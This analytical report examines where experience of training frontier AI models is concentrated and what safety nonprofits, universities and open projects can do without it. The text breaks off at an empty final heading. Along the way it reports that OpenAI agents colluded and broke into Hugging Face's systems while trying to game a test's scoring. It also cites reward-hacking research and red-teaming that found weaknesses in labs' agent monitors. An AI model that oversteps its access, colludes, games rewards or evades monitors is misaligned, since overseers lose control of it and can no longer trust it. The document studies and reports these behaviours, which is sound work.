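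A shortage of places to learn explains the concentration better than a shortage of capable people. The labs regularly hire able people who have never trained a large model and teach them. Joseph spent years on robotics before he joined OpenAI, where he found training models to write code "shockingly easy" by comparison. He thinks it has become harder since, because researchers have already made the easy improvements. Zeki Data, a firm that tracks AI talent, told Reuters that Anthropic had been hiring theoretical physicists.

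### Secrecy and pay

Outsiders used to learn about a lab's methods from its publications, but labs now publish much less about them. In 2020, about as many notable models came with open training code as without it. Stanford HAI reports that in 2025, developers released 80 of 95 notable models without training code and only 4 with fully open-source code. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose basic facts such as parameter counts and training time for several of their largest models. The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which measures how much developers disclose, fell from 58 to 40, according to a Fudan University commentary on the Stanford report.

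Companies were less open than universities even before this. Besiroglu and colleagues estimated from 94 conference papers introducing new models that an all-industry team was about 32 percentage points less likely to release its code than an all-academic one. The sample is small, so the exact size of the gap is uncertain. Labs also closely guard the structure of their training teams, according to Interconnects, partly because it would show which research gets the most compute.

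If the labs keep their methods secret, outsiders have to hire the people who know them, and the labs try to prevent that too. Fortune (2025) reports that Google DeepMind holds some researchers to noncompete clauses of six to twelve months on full pay. If frontier training runs keep growing at their recent rate, someone who sits out twelve months will return to runs about five times as large as the last one they saw. Confidentiality duties can last longer than the noncompete.

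Pay is another reason the experience stays in a few companies. Reuters' sources said that top OpenAI researchers regularly received more than $10 million a year and that DeepMind had offered packages of $20 million. When a few OpenAI researchers showed interest in joining Safe Superintelligence (SSI), the start-up of former OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI offered them $2 million bonuses and at least $20 million in extra equity to stay. Top engineers at big technology companies average about $542,000 a year in salary and equity, so $10 million is about 18 times as much.

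Pang's career illustrates how the market works. He spent more than 15 years at Google, building systems that support its services worldwide, and then led Apple's foundation models team for over four years. Meta hired him in July 2025 with a pay package reportedly worth more than $200 million over several years. According to *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, the offer exceeded what Apple paid any of its top leaders except the chief executive, and Apple declined to match it. Pang stayed at Meta for about seven months. OpenAI then hired him after pursuing him for months, according to Business Today, which cited The Information.

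Most of these figures come from unnamed sources, and they describe the top of the market. An ordinary member of a training team earns far less. The companies are also paying for more than experience of training runs, since Pang can lead a large organisation and hiring him weakens the rival he leaves. Still, Meta had already trained Llama 3 and could have promoted its own people, so it evidently thought that hiring someone with more experience would be quicker than developing its existing staff.

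Pang changed employers three times without leaving the small group of companies that train large models. Experience moves quite freely within that group. Microsoft hired more than 20 researchers and engineers from Google, and xAI hired over a dozen from Meta. Some people leave to found start-ups, but to keep training large models, they have to raise enough money to buy or rent a big cluster.

Pay can't be the whole explanation, because some researchers turn down the highest offer. Noam Brown, who worked on OpenAI's reasoning models, told Reuters that OpenAI wasn't his best financial option in 2023. He chose it because it would provide people and compute for the work he wanted to do. For someone like Brown, a university that matched OpenAI's salary would still be a poor place to work.

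Heath (2026) reported in *The AI frontier is closing* on a one-day meeting in San Francisco, where he found "overwhelming concern" among AI researchers, chief executives and academics about the concentration of power at the labs. He also judged the drain of talent to be real. His report is a journalist's impression of attendees who had gathered because they were worried about the subject, so it is weak evidence about how many people have moved.

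### DeepSeek

DeepSeek's example suggests that people can learn this work without being taught by someone at an established American lab. The company was founded in 2023, and in January 2025 it released R1, which the company said performed about as well as OpenAI's o1 on reasoning tasks.

In *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, a Hoover Institution paper, Zegart and Johnston (2025) traced the careers of the 223 people credited on DeepSeek's first five papers. They found affiliations for 201 of them in OpenAlex, a public research catalogue that records the institutions listed on each author's publications. Of these people, 111 (55%) had only been at Chinese institutions, and 49 had been at an American institution, 31 of them for just one year. Thirty-one people worked on all five papers. OpenAlex had affiliations for 28 of them, half of whom had spent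 time outside China.

One of the American affiliations is with Google, and none is with OpenAI or Anthropic. Almost all the others are with universities, hospitals and companies that don't train large language models. DeepSeek's staff appear to have learned to train large models without having worked at a leading American lab.

The data is a little shaky, however. The American institutions include Boston Children's Hospital, a cancer centre in Texas and a fuel-cell manufacturer, so OpenAlex has quite possibly confused some DeepSeek authors with other researchers of the same name. Such mistakes would mostly add false foreign affiliations, in which case the share who never left China is higher than 55%. OpenAlex could also miss real foreign jobs, because it records a job only if it appears on a publication, and an engineer can spend two years on a company's training team without publishing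 anything. The study tracks where people wrote papers, which is only a rough guide to where they learned to train models.

Zegart and Johnston also dispute the popular story that DeepSeek succeeded with beginners. DeepSeek's authors had a median of 249 citations, fairly close to the 338 for authors listed on OpenAI's o1 system card, and the group of 31 had a median of 501. Researchers with those counts have solid academic careers, but someone can collect 500 citations without ever using more than a few GPUs.

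The company's own papers are more informative about how the team learned. According to the first paper, published scaling laws disagreed with one another, so the team ran its own studies before training a model with 67 billion parameters. Two larger models followed within a year, both of them mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. The table gives estimates of their compute, based on the usual rule of thumb and counting only the active parameters, and includes Meta's largest Llama 3 model for comparison.

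| Model | Date | Active parameters | Training tokens | Approximate compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek LLM | January 2024 | 67 billion | 2 trillion | 8×10^23 |
| DeepSeek-V2 | May 2024 | 21 billion | 8.1 trillion | 1×10^24 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3×10^24 |
| Llama 3, largest version | July 2024 | 405 billion | about 15.6 trillion | 3.8×10^25 |

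DeepSeek's team appears to have learned by doing. It increased its compute about fourfold in eleven months, completing a model at each step. By V3, the team reported that it had no loss spikes it couldn't recover from and never had to return to an earlier checkpoint.

But V3 wasn't a frontier-scale run. It used less than a tenth of the compute of the largest Llama 3 model and, by Epoch AI's estimate, less than a thirtieth of that of Grok 3, which came out two months later. DeepSeek's team had learned to get excellent results with less compute, which is arguably the harder skill, but the five papers don't show that the team could have kept 100,000 chips working together.

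DeepSeek also spent heavily to gain this experience. The widely quoted $6 million cost of V3 covers only the final run, at about $2 for each of the 2.8 million GPU-hours, which is a believable rental price. Experts cited by Zegart and Johnston put the true compute costs closer to half a billion dollars. If they are right, a group following DeepSeek's path would not need anyone from OpenAI, but it would need a budget far beyond that of most universities and nonprofits.

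The Hoover Institution's June 2026 update covers two more papers, including the April one on DeepSeek-V4. The number of authors had grown to 356, and 145 of the 271 with known affiliations (53.5%, slightly down) had only ever been at Chinese institutions. The group credited on every paper still had 31 members, but the researchers had changed their rules for including authors, so these may not all be the same people. Interconnects would predict this pattern, in which the core stays at about 30 people while the company grows.

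DeepSeek is good evidence that people can learn to train frontier models outside the established labs. A capable team with enough chips, money and time can apparently teach itself most of the job from published work and its own mistakes. Chips and money aren't enough on their own, though. Meta had plenty of both, but Interconnects judged from the gaps between Meta's releases that the company was still looking for a way of working that used them well.

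DeepSeek fits the claim that people gain this experience inside companies with very large clusters, because it is such a company. Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai fit it too. For a safety researcher at a university, each of these companies is another possible employer, though probably one in China. DeepSeek helps outsiders more than most companies do, since it publishes its model weights and fairly detailed reports, but they still have to find a cluster to practise on.

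## Which safety work needs this experience, and how do nonprofits manage without it?

A lot of safety work doesn't involve a large training run. Some researchers test models that companies have already trained, and others study the internals of models that anyone can download. But researchers can answer some questions only by training a model in a particular way, and a few questions depend on records that exist only inside a lab. The table sorts six kinds of work by how much frontier-scale training experience helps. The ratings are a judgement, and individual projects vary.

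| Work | What it takes | How much frontier-scale experience helps |
|---|---|---|
| Testing a finished model | Access to the model and well-designed tests | Little |
| Interpretability on open-weight models | The model's parameters and a few GPUs | Little |
| Fine-tuning a model to show a chosen fault | Suitable data and tens of chip-hours | Little |
| Pretraining models to test data filtering | Tens of thousands of chip-hours and people who have pretrained before | Somewhat, though smaller runs teach most of it |
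| Studying faults that arise in large-scale RL | A lab's checkpoints, training tasks and records | A lot |
| Judging a lab's claims about its own training | Internal data and interviews with staff | A lot for some claims, little for others |

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, does a lot of the first kind of work. Its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists evaluations of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 5.5, which METR tested in partnership with the developers, and of models from DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen family, which it tested with no company involvement.

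Interpretability researchers examine a model's parameters and internal activity to work out how it produces its answers. An open-weight model is enough for most of this work, and the best ones are only six to twelve months behind the labs' own models, according to *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025).

Researchers also fine-tune models until a fault appears, often to test whether a safeguard holds. O'Brien and colleagues did this when they tried to teach weapons-related biology to models whose training data had contained very little of it. Each attempt took about 17 hours on two GPUs, or 34 chip-hours. Pretraining one of the models had taken about 15,600 chip-hours, about 460 times as much.

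### Pretraining as a safety experiment

Those models came from a joint project of EleutherAI, a nonprofit that trains open models, and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body. The team wanted to make open-weight models harder to misuse. Developers usually add safeguards in post-training, but anyone who downloads a model can fine-tune it, and a few hundred steps consistently remove these safeguards. The team therefore tried to keep dangerous knowledge out of the models from the start by filtering the pretraining data.

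Testing the idea takes at least two pretraining runs that differ only in their data, because nobody can tell from a finished model alone what it would have been like if it had not been trained on certain documents.

The filter has two stages. The team first used an open-weight model from Meta to extract specialist terms from about 15,000 biology papers, which produced a blocklist of 6,178 terms. Documents containing at least two of these terms went to a small language model, which selected the ones to remove. A stricter version skipped the second stage and removed every document the blocklist flagged, about 8% of the pretraining documents. O'Brien and colleagues calculated that the two-stage filter added less than 1% to the computing operations of a training run. But the filtering occupied 80 GPUs for a day and a half, or about 2,900 chip-hours, which is close to a fifth of the chip time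 one training run took.

Each model has about 6.9 billion parameters and learned from 550 billion tokens. The usual rule of thumb, 6 × N × D, gives 2.3×10^22 FLOP. The team measured a higher multiplier, mainly because its software recalculated some intermediate results to save memory:

C ≈ 8.32 × 6.86×10^9 × 5.5×10^11 ≈ 3.1×10^22 FLOP

Each GPU performed about 5.58×10^14 operations a second, so a run took five days on 128 GPUs. That speed is 56% of the manufacturer's figure. Not counting the extra calculations, it is about 41%, in line with the 39 to 42% that *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* reported.

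These runs are tiny by a lab's standards. Grok 4 used about 16,000 times as much compute. One $476,000 compute contract covered all the pretraining. At $2.50 to $3.50 per chip-hour, that would pay for roughly nine to twelve full runs.

The team also kept the training as routine as it could. It copied the design of Pythia, a family of models that EleutherAI had published in 2023, and used EleutherAI's training software. Three of the ten researchers had worked on Pythia, including Kyle O'Brien, who led the pretraining. The compute provider, Prime Intellect, helped when the cluster had hardware trouble. The project needed people who had pretrained models before, but they could get enough experience from earlier open projects.

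The filtering worked, though better on some tests than on others. The test questions are harmless stand-ins for dangerous knowledge, and each has four possible answers, so guessing gets about 25%. On a version without the easily guessed questions, the unfiltered model scored 43% and the strictly filtered one 35%. When the models had to rate each answer without seeing the others, the unfiltered model scored 36% and the filtered one 24%, no better than guessing. Filtering had little effect on general knowledge, lowering the score on MMLU, a broad exam, from 44.9% to 43.2%.

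The missing knowledge was also hard to restore. The filtered models resisted 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of relevant papers, more than ten times what the best post-training safeguards had withstood. But they could still use dangerous information supplied to them, for example through a search tool. None of the safeguards the team tried withstood an attack that combined fine-tuning with supplied text.

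The team also tried adding false biology to the training data, because Anthropic had published a proof of concept for changing a model's beliefs by training it on invented documents. This did no better than filtering alone, and often raised the models' scores on the dangerous questions. The researchers suspect that so much text about biology helped the models exploit shortcuts in the tests. An outside team that trains its own models can contribute by publishing failures like this, even when it works far below the frontier.

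It's less clear what the main result means for a frontier model. The team stopped training for logistical and financial reasons once the unfiltered model passed 50% on the original version of the test, and its models are weaker than other open models of similar size. These runs don't show whether filtering would still work with thousands of times more compute. Filtering may also work only for facts. Two other groups filtered out toxic or harmful text, and their models were sometimes easier to attack than unfiltered ones.

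### Faults that appear in a lab's own RL

Researchers can't study every problem in a model with 6.9 billion parameters. Reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score in RL without doing what the designers wanted, is one that is hard to study from outside AI companies. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) argues that reward hacking is no longer just a collection of separate bugs, because large models can reason about how people evaluate them. It also cites evidence that the behavior carries over widely to other situations.

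A small group can deliberately produce reward hacking with an open-weight model and a badly written scoring program, but that doesn't show what a lab's real training does to its models. Anthropic's 2025 paper on this question, *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL*, relied on the company's own training environments (the tasks a model practises on and the programs that score it). An outside team that builds its own environments and gets a different result can't easily tell whether the original finding was fragile or the environments were too different.

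METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident is a good example of how much outsiders can do. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during a cybersecurity test. *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, in Tom's Guide, reports that METR documented what happened together with Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit. METR's *Featured Research* dates the resulting report to 26 August and lists it as work done in partnership with a developer.

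METR found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to work out how the test was scored, rather than to steal the answers. An investigator can reach findings like these from records of what the agents did and wrote, without ever having trained a model.

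Such records can't show why the models had learned to behave this way, since quite different kinds of training could produce the same messages. According to Tom's Guide, METR's proposed approach to investigating incidents includes transcripts, interviews with employees and a study of the training conditions that might have encouraged the behaviour. Training experience would help most with studying those conditions, because somebody has to go through the tasks and scoring rules and judge which ones could have rewarded the behaviour.

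METR may now get closer to answering that question. Under an agreement of November 2026, it will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest RL run so far, using checkpoints, the model's recorded attempts and monitoring records. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, METR had wanted the agreement to let it analyse internal incidents too, and gave Hugging Face as its example.

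### Checking a lab's account of itself

Outsiders can find serious problems in a lab's claims without knowing much about training. METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report that dealt with automated research and development, and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Several of its objections concerned a staff survey, which had too few respondents, overly coarse questions, and a framing that could have affected the answers. Anyone who knows survey methods well could have raised these objections.

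METR then got much better access. It spent about 11 weeks, from mid-August to late October, studying internal data and interviewing employees to find out whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's work. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's finding that, since October 2025, the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen about 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the reason, and it attributed most of the acceleration to help from AI.

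Staff who used the company's most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive, on average. This doesn't strictly contradict the figure of 1.9 for benchmark progress, because individual productivity is a different measure. But the gap is a good reason for an assessor to want more than the staff's impressions.

Readers have to take much of this on trust. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but said publishing the details risked giving other companies "a roadmap" for going faster.

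Someone who has run large training jobs would probably have found that evidence easier to interpret, though perhaps not easy. METR wrote that much of it had several plausible interpretations and that Anthropic's own researchers were also very uncertain about it. Access to private data did let METR disagree with the company on an important point. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of mid-July was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

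### Does safety research have to sit beside frontier training?

Anthropic's *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023) makes the best-known case that safety research needs frontier models, and uses it to justify a safety-minded company training them. It argues that some of the worst dangers may appear only in systems close to human ability, so researchers can't study them in weaker ones. Some safety methods, such as having models debate each other or criticise their own answers, work only when the models are capable enough. Researchers also need to see how problems and remedies change with scale. And if large models are dangerous, convincing evidence of that will have to come from large models. The paper acknowledges that a safety-minded company at the frontier may speed up the race it worries about.

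Anthropic has since put more weight on what outsiders can't see. McCandlish said in November 2026 that outside observers struggle to judge the speed of progress because most research happens inside the labs. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that in October, Anthropic explained why it was letting evaluators in by comparing the arrangement to banking, where regulators place examiners inside a large bank because it knows its own risks better than any outsider does.

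MATS Research, which runs a fellowship for new safety researchers, distinguishes research roles at the labs from implementation roles, in which engineers build safety measures into products. These engineers must reduce harmful answers without making the model worse at coding, following instructions or getting facts right. MATS says that this work "cannot be studied outside frontier labs".

The main weakness of the *Core Views* argument is that most of it concerns access to powerful models, which people can have without experience of training them. A researcher testing whether two models can usefully debate each other needs two capable models, but it matters little whether the researcher has ever restarted a failed training run. An outsider with good enough access can do the work, and often needs only a company's permission to get that access.

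Recent tests of the labs' own monitoring systems support this. According to METR's *Updates*, one METR employee spent three weeks in early 2026 attacking some of the systems that monitor Anthropic's internal agents and found several new vulnerabilities. In October, METR reported a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI, in which one of its employees and one from Redwood Research also found new vulnerabilities. The outside testers found these weaknesses in a total of nine person-weeks, without either company having to teach them to pretrain a model first.

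This doesn't answer the argument about implementation roles, or help an outsider who wants to know what an unpublished training method does. But nobody has measured how much useful safety research falls into those two categories. For the first three kinds of work in the table, frontier-scale experience looks like a small advantage at most. For the fourth, a nonprofit with experience of smaller training runs produced a strong study. For the last two, someone with years of lab experience but no access to the records would do little better than anyone else.

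### What employers ask for

Frontier-scale training experience hardly appears in surveys of what nonprofits look for, as one would expect it to if they badly lacked people who have it.

In late 2025, MATS Research held 23 interviews with hiring managers, research leads and funders. It found that the main shortage was of senior researchers who could supervise junior ones. Because supervision was scarce, employers wanted people who could set their own direction and work with little help, and they relied heavily on recommendations from trusted colleagues. They also valued "research taste", the ability to tell which projects are worth doing. Of the qualities they wanted, the closest to training experience was the ability to navigate a large production codebase. MATS describes the result as a synthesis of impressions, not a quantitative study.

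BlueDot, which runs courses for people entering the field, spoke to more than ten hiring managers and got much the same answer. They wanted people who could own and lead work and who cared about the risks of AI. The strong engineer it describes can design complex systems, such as databases and machine learning pipelines, and has shipped good code in a demanding job, but BlueDot doesn't mention large-scale training. It presents its profiles as illustrative, and its article ends by recommending a BlueDot course.

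*The entry-level cliff in AI safety hiring* (AIS Hiring Snapshot, 2026) covers job advertisements for 69 roles open at eight safety organisations on 17 June 2026. Forty-six per cent had an explicitly senior title, and 6%, or about four roles, were open to people early in their careers. Only 11 specified a minimum number of years of experience, and the median minimum was four years. The analysis didn't count particular skills, so it can't show how many of the roles called for experience of training models.

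The broadest review is *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), which draws on posts and documents spanning about three years, collected in April 2026. It projects that 2,000 to 2,500 people will finish research fellowships in 2026, and finds that the field lacks senior researchers to mentor them. Research managers seem especially hard to find, and the field may also need more information security specialists. The review relies partly on the MATS and BlueDot findings, so it doesn't independently confirm them. It also notes that many available sources are outdated or unreliable.

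None of this supports calling frontier-scale training experience the scarcest skill in AI safety. The evidence is thin, though, and hiring managers may not ask for experience they don't expect to find. An organisation that can't hire anyone who has run a large training job will probably choose research that doesn't require that experience, and so have no reason to advertise for it. Some of the senior researchers employers want may also have developed their skills at an AI company, but the surveys don't show how many.

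### Getting by without it

Nonprofits can gain this experience by hiring people who have worked at AI companies. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, previously worked at OpenAI. But BlueDot says the typical AI safety employer has fewer than 50 people and can't match the salaries at large technology companies. METR is unusually well funded, with about $71 million in commitments over six months of 2026, but that would pay only seven people for a year at the $10 million that top OpenAI researchers have reportedly received annually. Former employees also have confidentiality duties that limit what they can share.

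Partnerships are a cheaper option for nonprofits. EleutherAI, which had training experience, worked with safety researchers at AISI. METR gets models and internal data from the companies it evaluates. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that METR takes donations but no payment for this work. METR does accept free use of the companies' models. It therefore doesn't depend on the companies for income, but it can't do the work if they stop cooperating.

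In September 2026, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a lab with access like an employee's. Sam Altman made the same pledge for OpenAI that month.

Anthropic went first, announcing on 15 October that six METR employees had office space, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that customer data, legally privileged material and the architecture of the models are off limits. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may dispute in public without revealing what they cover. Other evaluators are starting with less access. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing one chapter of a risk report and needs approval to publish.

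The METR assessment that found faster progress at Anthropic was a separate project that had begun earlier, so it isn't a result of the pledge.

Some of the other choices raise concerns about independence. Anthropic's first named evaluator was the consulting firm Accenture, which already ran a joint business group with Anthropic. Tom's Guide describes an open letter in which several evaluators called for embedded assessors to have no other major business ties to the labs they assess.

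OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. Apollo Research will send a team of six for four months to study whether models could secretly work against their developers, including whether training gave them a reason to. Transluce will spend six weeks on OpenAI's alignment tests. Goodfire will analyse models' internals during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers, and METR's work covers the large RL run. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as saying that assessors will get model checkpoints, source code, training data and access to the people responsible, depending on what each evaluation requires.

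That is a lot of access by past standards, but Mowshowitz argues that it falls well short of Altman's promise. The engagements are short, the assessors can't read the company's internal Slack messages, and OpenAI limits whom they can talk to. None of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it another way. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired, all closely involved with the Hugging Face report, also see the agreements as a retreat from the promise. Mowshowitz still thinks the four are good choices and would welcome the pilot as a first step.

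By late November, Anthropic had delivered something close to what it promised, at least for one evaluator, while OpenAI had delivered a narrower set of pilots. Neither arrangement had run long enough to show what employee-like access adds to an assessment.

Embedding will probably spread training experience only slowly. An evaluator can read a run's records and question the people who managed it, but people learn most from making the decisions, which evaluators don't do. Anthropic treats details of training and compute as trade secrets, and it withholds its architectures partly because evaluators may also work for other companies. According to Clubic, even METR colleagues who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects can't see the work of the six METR employees, so most of what the six learn about training there will stay with them.

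## How far can universities and open projects build the experience themselves?

### The ordinary university group

A university researcher who wants to train a model can typically use four GPUs for a few days. This figure comes from an April 2024 survey of 50 academic AI researchers at 35 institutions, reported in *$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues, 2024). Some respondents could use four GPUs for weeks, or 8 to 16 for days. At one American liberal arts college, the only GPUs were four consumer graphics cards in a desktop computer.

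Few of them can rent more, since 85% had no budget for cloud computing. Buying is usually cheaper. A machine with eight A100s, a common data-centre GPU, cost less than $200,000, while reserving one from Amazon for five years cost about $650,000. At 41% of respondents' institutions, the cluster couldn't run a single job on several machines, so people there can't practise spreading a model over a cluster. Only 17% ran pretraining experiments, and those models had fewer than 1 billion parameters. Most used their GPUs to fine-tune or run existing models, or to train small ones.

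The sample is small, and the researchers recruited participants through word of mouth, Twitter and Slack, so people who were annoyed about their hardware may have been more likely to take part.

Khandelwal and colleagues also estimated what such a group could train. Pythia-1B, a model with 1 billion parameters, originally took 64 GPUs three days. They calculated that four A100s could do the job in 18 days, which is 72 GPU-days instead of 192. They timed a few training steps on random data and multiplied by the number of steps in the full run. Because they didn't retrain the model, the 18 days leave out time lost to crashes, mistakes and waiting for free GPUs.

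With default settings, the same job would take 41 days. Part of the difference comes from options that save memory. One of them discards intermediate results and recalculates them later. This adds computation, but the freed memory lets each GPU process more text at once, and in some setups the best choice of options cut training time by as much as 71%. There are up to 22 combinations, and a middling one takes 2.3 times as long as the best. An experienced engineer would have a fair idea which to try, while the researchers' software tests them all in a few hours.

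They write in their conclusion that "there even appears to be an expertise gap related to larger-scale training". They didn't measure this gap, but the factor of 2.3 gives some idea of what a group may lose if nobody in it knows the options.

These figures are more than two years old, though newer ones look similar. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examined 5,889 papers on large general-purpose models that eight leading conferences accepted between 2022 and 2024, and surveyed 229 first authors. The median project used four GPUs, and most used between one and eight throughout the period. Only pretraining projects used clearly more. Papers are an unreliable source for these numbers. Only about one in six says how many GPUs were used, and of the 140 papers that could be compared with what their authors told the researchers,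 46% reported fewer GPUs than the authors had used. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, 2026) still relied on the 2024 survey to describe the computing resources academics have, so there may not be a better one.

A university owns far more GPUs than any one student can use. *Institutional Research Computing Capabilities in Australia* (2025) lists totals for eight universities in 2024, from 38 GPUs at the University of Western Australia to 490 at Monash, and 1,775 across all eight. Many of these were old or designed for lighter work. Even if a university gave one group all its GPUs for a month, the group would have only a few hundred mismatched chips.

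### Public computing

Governments have tried to help by giving researchers time on shared machines. According to Allen and Taufer, the pilot of the United States' National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) supported about 900 research teams and educators in its first two and a half years. An older US programme, ACCESS, offers allocations ranging from small ones that are approved quickly to large ones that researchers compete for. In September 2026, the National Science Foundation awarded $35 million for a NAIRR operations centre led by the San Diego Supercomputer Center. The operations centre is now working out how a permanent version of NAIRR should run. Britain's Isambard-AI supercomputer in Bristol serves a similar purpose.

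From 2014 to 2023, the most research-intensive universities, known as "R1", accounted for about 71% of the users of America's shared machines and roughly three-quarters of the computing time used. Smaller institutions often lack the staff and time to apply for access.

It's much less clear whether these schemes supply engineers as well as chips. Allen and Taufer include technical staff among the things researchers increasingly need, and ask whether people at poorer institutions know how to use the national machines. Most supercomputing centres have support staff who can help a newcomer get a job running. But few of these staff are likely to have pretrained a large language model, and a user needs someone with that experience to judge whether an odd loss curve is a problem.

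Switzerland has perhaps the best example of a public scheme that brings chips and people together. One of the survey's respondents said the Swiss AI Initiative would soon have 10,000 H100s, the generation of GPU after the A100, for all Swiss universities. The initiative then organised a joint project in which researchers from the two federal technology institutes worked with the national supercomputing centre to train a large model, Apertus. People working on a run of that size could learn from each other in a way they couldn't have if the initiative had divided the chips among hundreds of groups.

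### Projects that train in the open

Ai2 has published the most useful detail about what a training project outside the labs involves. Tülu 3, its 2024 post-training project, had more than 20 authors and used between 100 and 600 GPUs at a time for four to five months, according to Interconnects. That comes to between 290,000 and 2.2 million GPU-hours. At its peak, the project used more GPUs than any of the eight Australian universities owned. Much of this compute went into experimental training runs, which produced hundreds of the roughly 1,000 checkpoints that the team evaluated.

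Most of that effort went into finding out what works. Interconnects estimates that new work takes about ten times the resources of repeating something well documented, and says two to four focused engineers could now apply the Tülu 3 approach. A company that wants a small model to run locally could make a lot of progress with about 100 H100s. For a state-of-the-art model with more than 7 billion parameters, Interconnects says it's probably not worth trying with fewer than 500.

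Olmo 3 was a bigger undertaking, because Ai2 did the pretraining too. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes models with 7 and 32 billion parameters. Of its 67 authors, 30 are core contributors, which is about the size of the constant group at DeepSeek. Eight of the 30 also list a university, so the project gives at least a few academics experience they could hardly get on campus.

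The larger model took about 56 days on a cluster of 1,024 H100s, which would cost $2.75 million at $2 per GPU-hour. The team reported elapsed time as well as chip-hours, and broke down how people spent that time.

| Stage of Olmo 3 32B | GPUs | Elapsed time | What took the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining, first part | 512 | 9.5 days | Training, including restarts after crashes |
| Pretraining, second part | 1,024 | 35 days | The same on twice as many GPUs |
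| Mid-training | Two runs on 512 each | 1.5 days | Training two versions and merging them |
| Training on long documents | 1,024 | About 1 day | Training, merging and tests |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Four runs on 256 each | About 2 days | Trying four learning rates, then choosing |
| Preference tuning | 64 per run | Several days | An 18-hour job that an unstable cluster dragged out |
| RL | Not stated | About 5 days | Training, with at least a day lost to stability problems |

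In preference tuning, a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. Ettinger and colleagues explain that the team ran the post-training stages several times with different settings because there is less theory for predicting which settings will work.

The paper also contains enough information to estimate how much pretraining time the team lost. At full speed, each GPU processed 1,960 tokens a second, so 5.5 trillion tokens should have taken

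5.5×10^12 ÷ 1,960 ÷ 3,600 ≈ 780,000 GPU-hours

The run actually took about 977,000, so roughly a fifth of the chip time was lost to crashes, restarts and slow running. ByteDance lost only 3% on nine times as many GPUs, although its figure may not count slow running. Ai2 probably had less reliable equipment, less practised staff or both, but its staff clearly got a lot of practice at handling interruptions.

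The $2.75 million leaves out salaries and most of the experiments. According to *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026), the team also used about 4.9 million GPU-hours on Frontier, an American government supercomputer, to generate synthetic training data. Frontier's chips are weaker than H100s, so these hours aren't comparable to H100 hours, but a public machine can still provide a lot of compute to a team that knows how to use it. Generating text also suits such a machine well, because each chip can work on its own and one failure needn't stop the others.

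Few universities could pay for this from their ordinary budgets. Allen and Taufer put median annual spending on computing research at $14.9 million at R1 universities, and at $6.1 million at those in states covered by a federal programme to make their research more competitive. Olmo 3's 56 days of training would cost 18% of the first amount and 45% of the second.

A public project can save most of the money by continuing the pretraining of somebody else's model. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), which advises governments on this choice, lists a version of Llama adapted to Southeast Asian languages with about 76,000 GPU-hours, an eighteenth of Olmo 3's total. The team still has to choose data and run a job on nearly 200 GPUs, but it doesn't learn to design a model or manage the early part of training.

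Like Olmo, Apertus and Stanford's Marin publish training data and intermediate versions as well as finished models. The larger Apertus model has 70 billion parameters and was trained on about 15 trillion tokens, which took about six times as much compute as Olmo 3. The larger Marin model is the same size as Olmo 3.

More compute didn't produce better scores. Olmo 3 got 61.9 on Ai2's combined maths tests, against 49.3 for Marin and 39.7 for Apertus, and the order was the same for code. Ai2 chose these tests and used them to guide its own decisions, which gave Olmo an advantage. But Olmo 3 also beat Marin and Apertus on all four tests Ai2 had held back until release. Apertus had other priorities, such as covering a very large number of languages. Still, the results suggest a team can get much better at choosing data and running experiments without using more chips. Ai2 had already trained two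 generations of Olmo before Olmo 3.

Open projects are also getting larger. On 3 September 2026, IFM, a research institute in Abu Dhabi, released six K2 Horizon models with their data, code and intermediate checkpoints. CNA's *Abu Dhabi AI institute releases fully open-source models with training data, code* puts the largest at 375 billion parameters, more than ten times the size of Olmo 3. The release is part of the United Arab Emirates' effort to become a global centre for AI, so IFM probably has support that few universities can count on.

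### What the guides and records pass on

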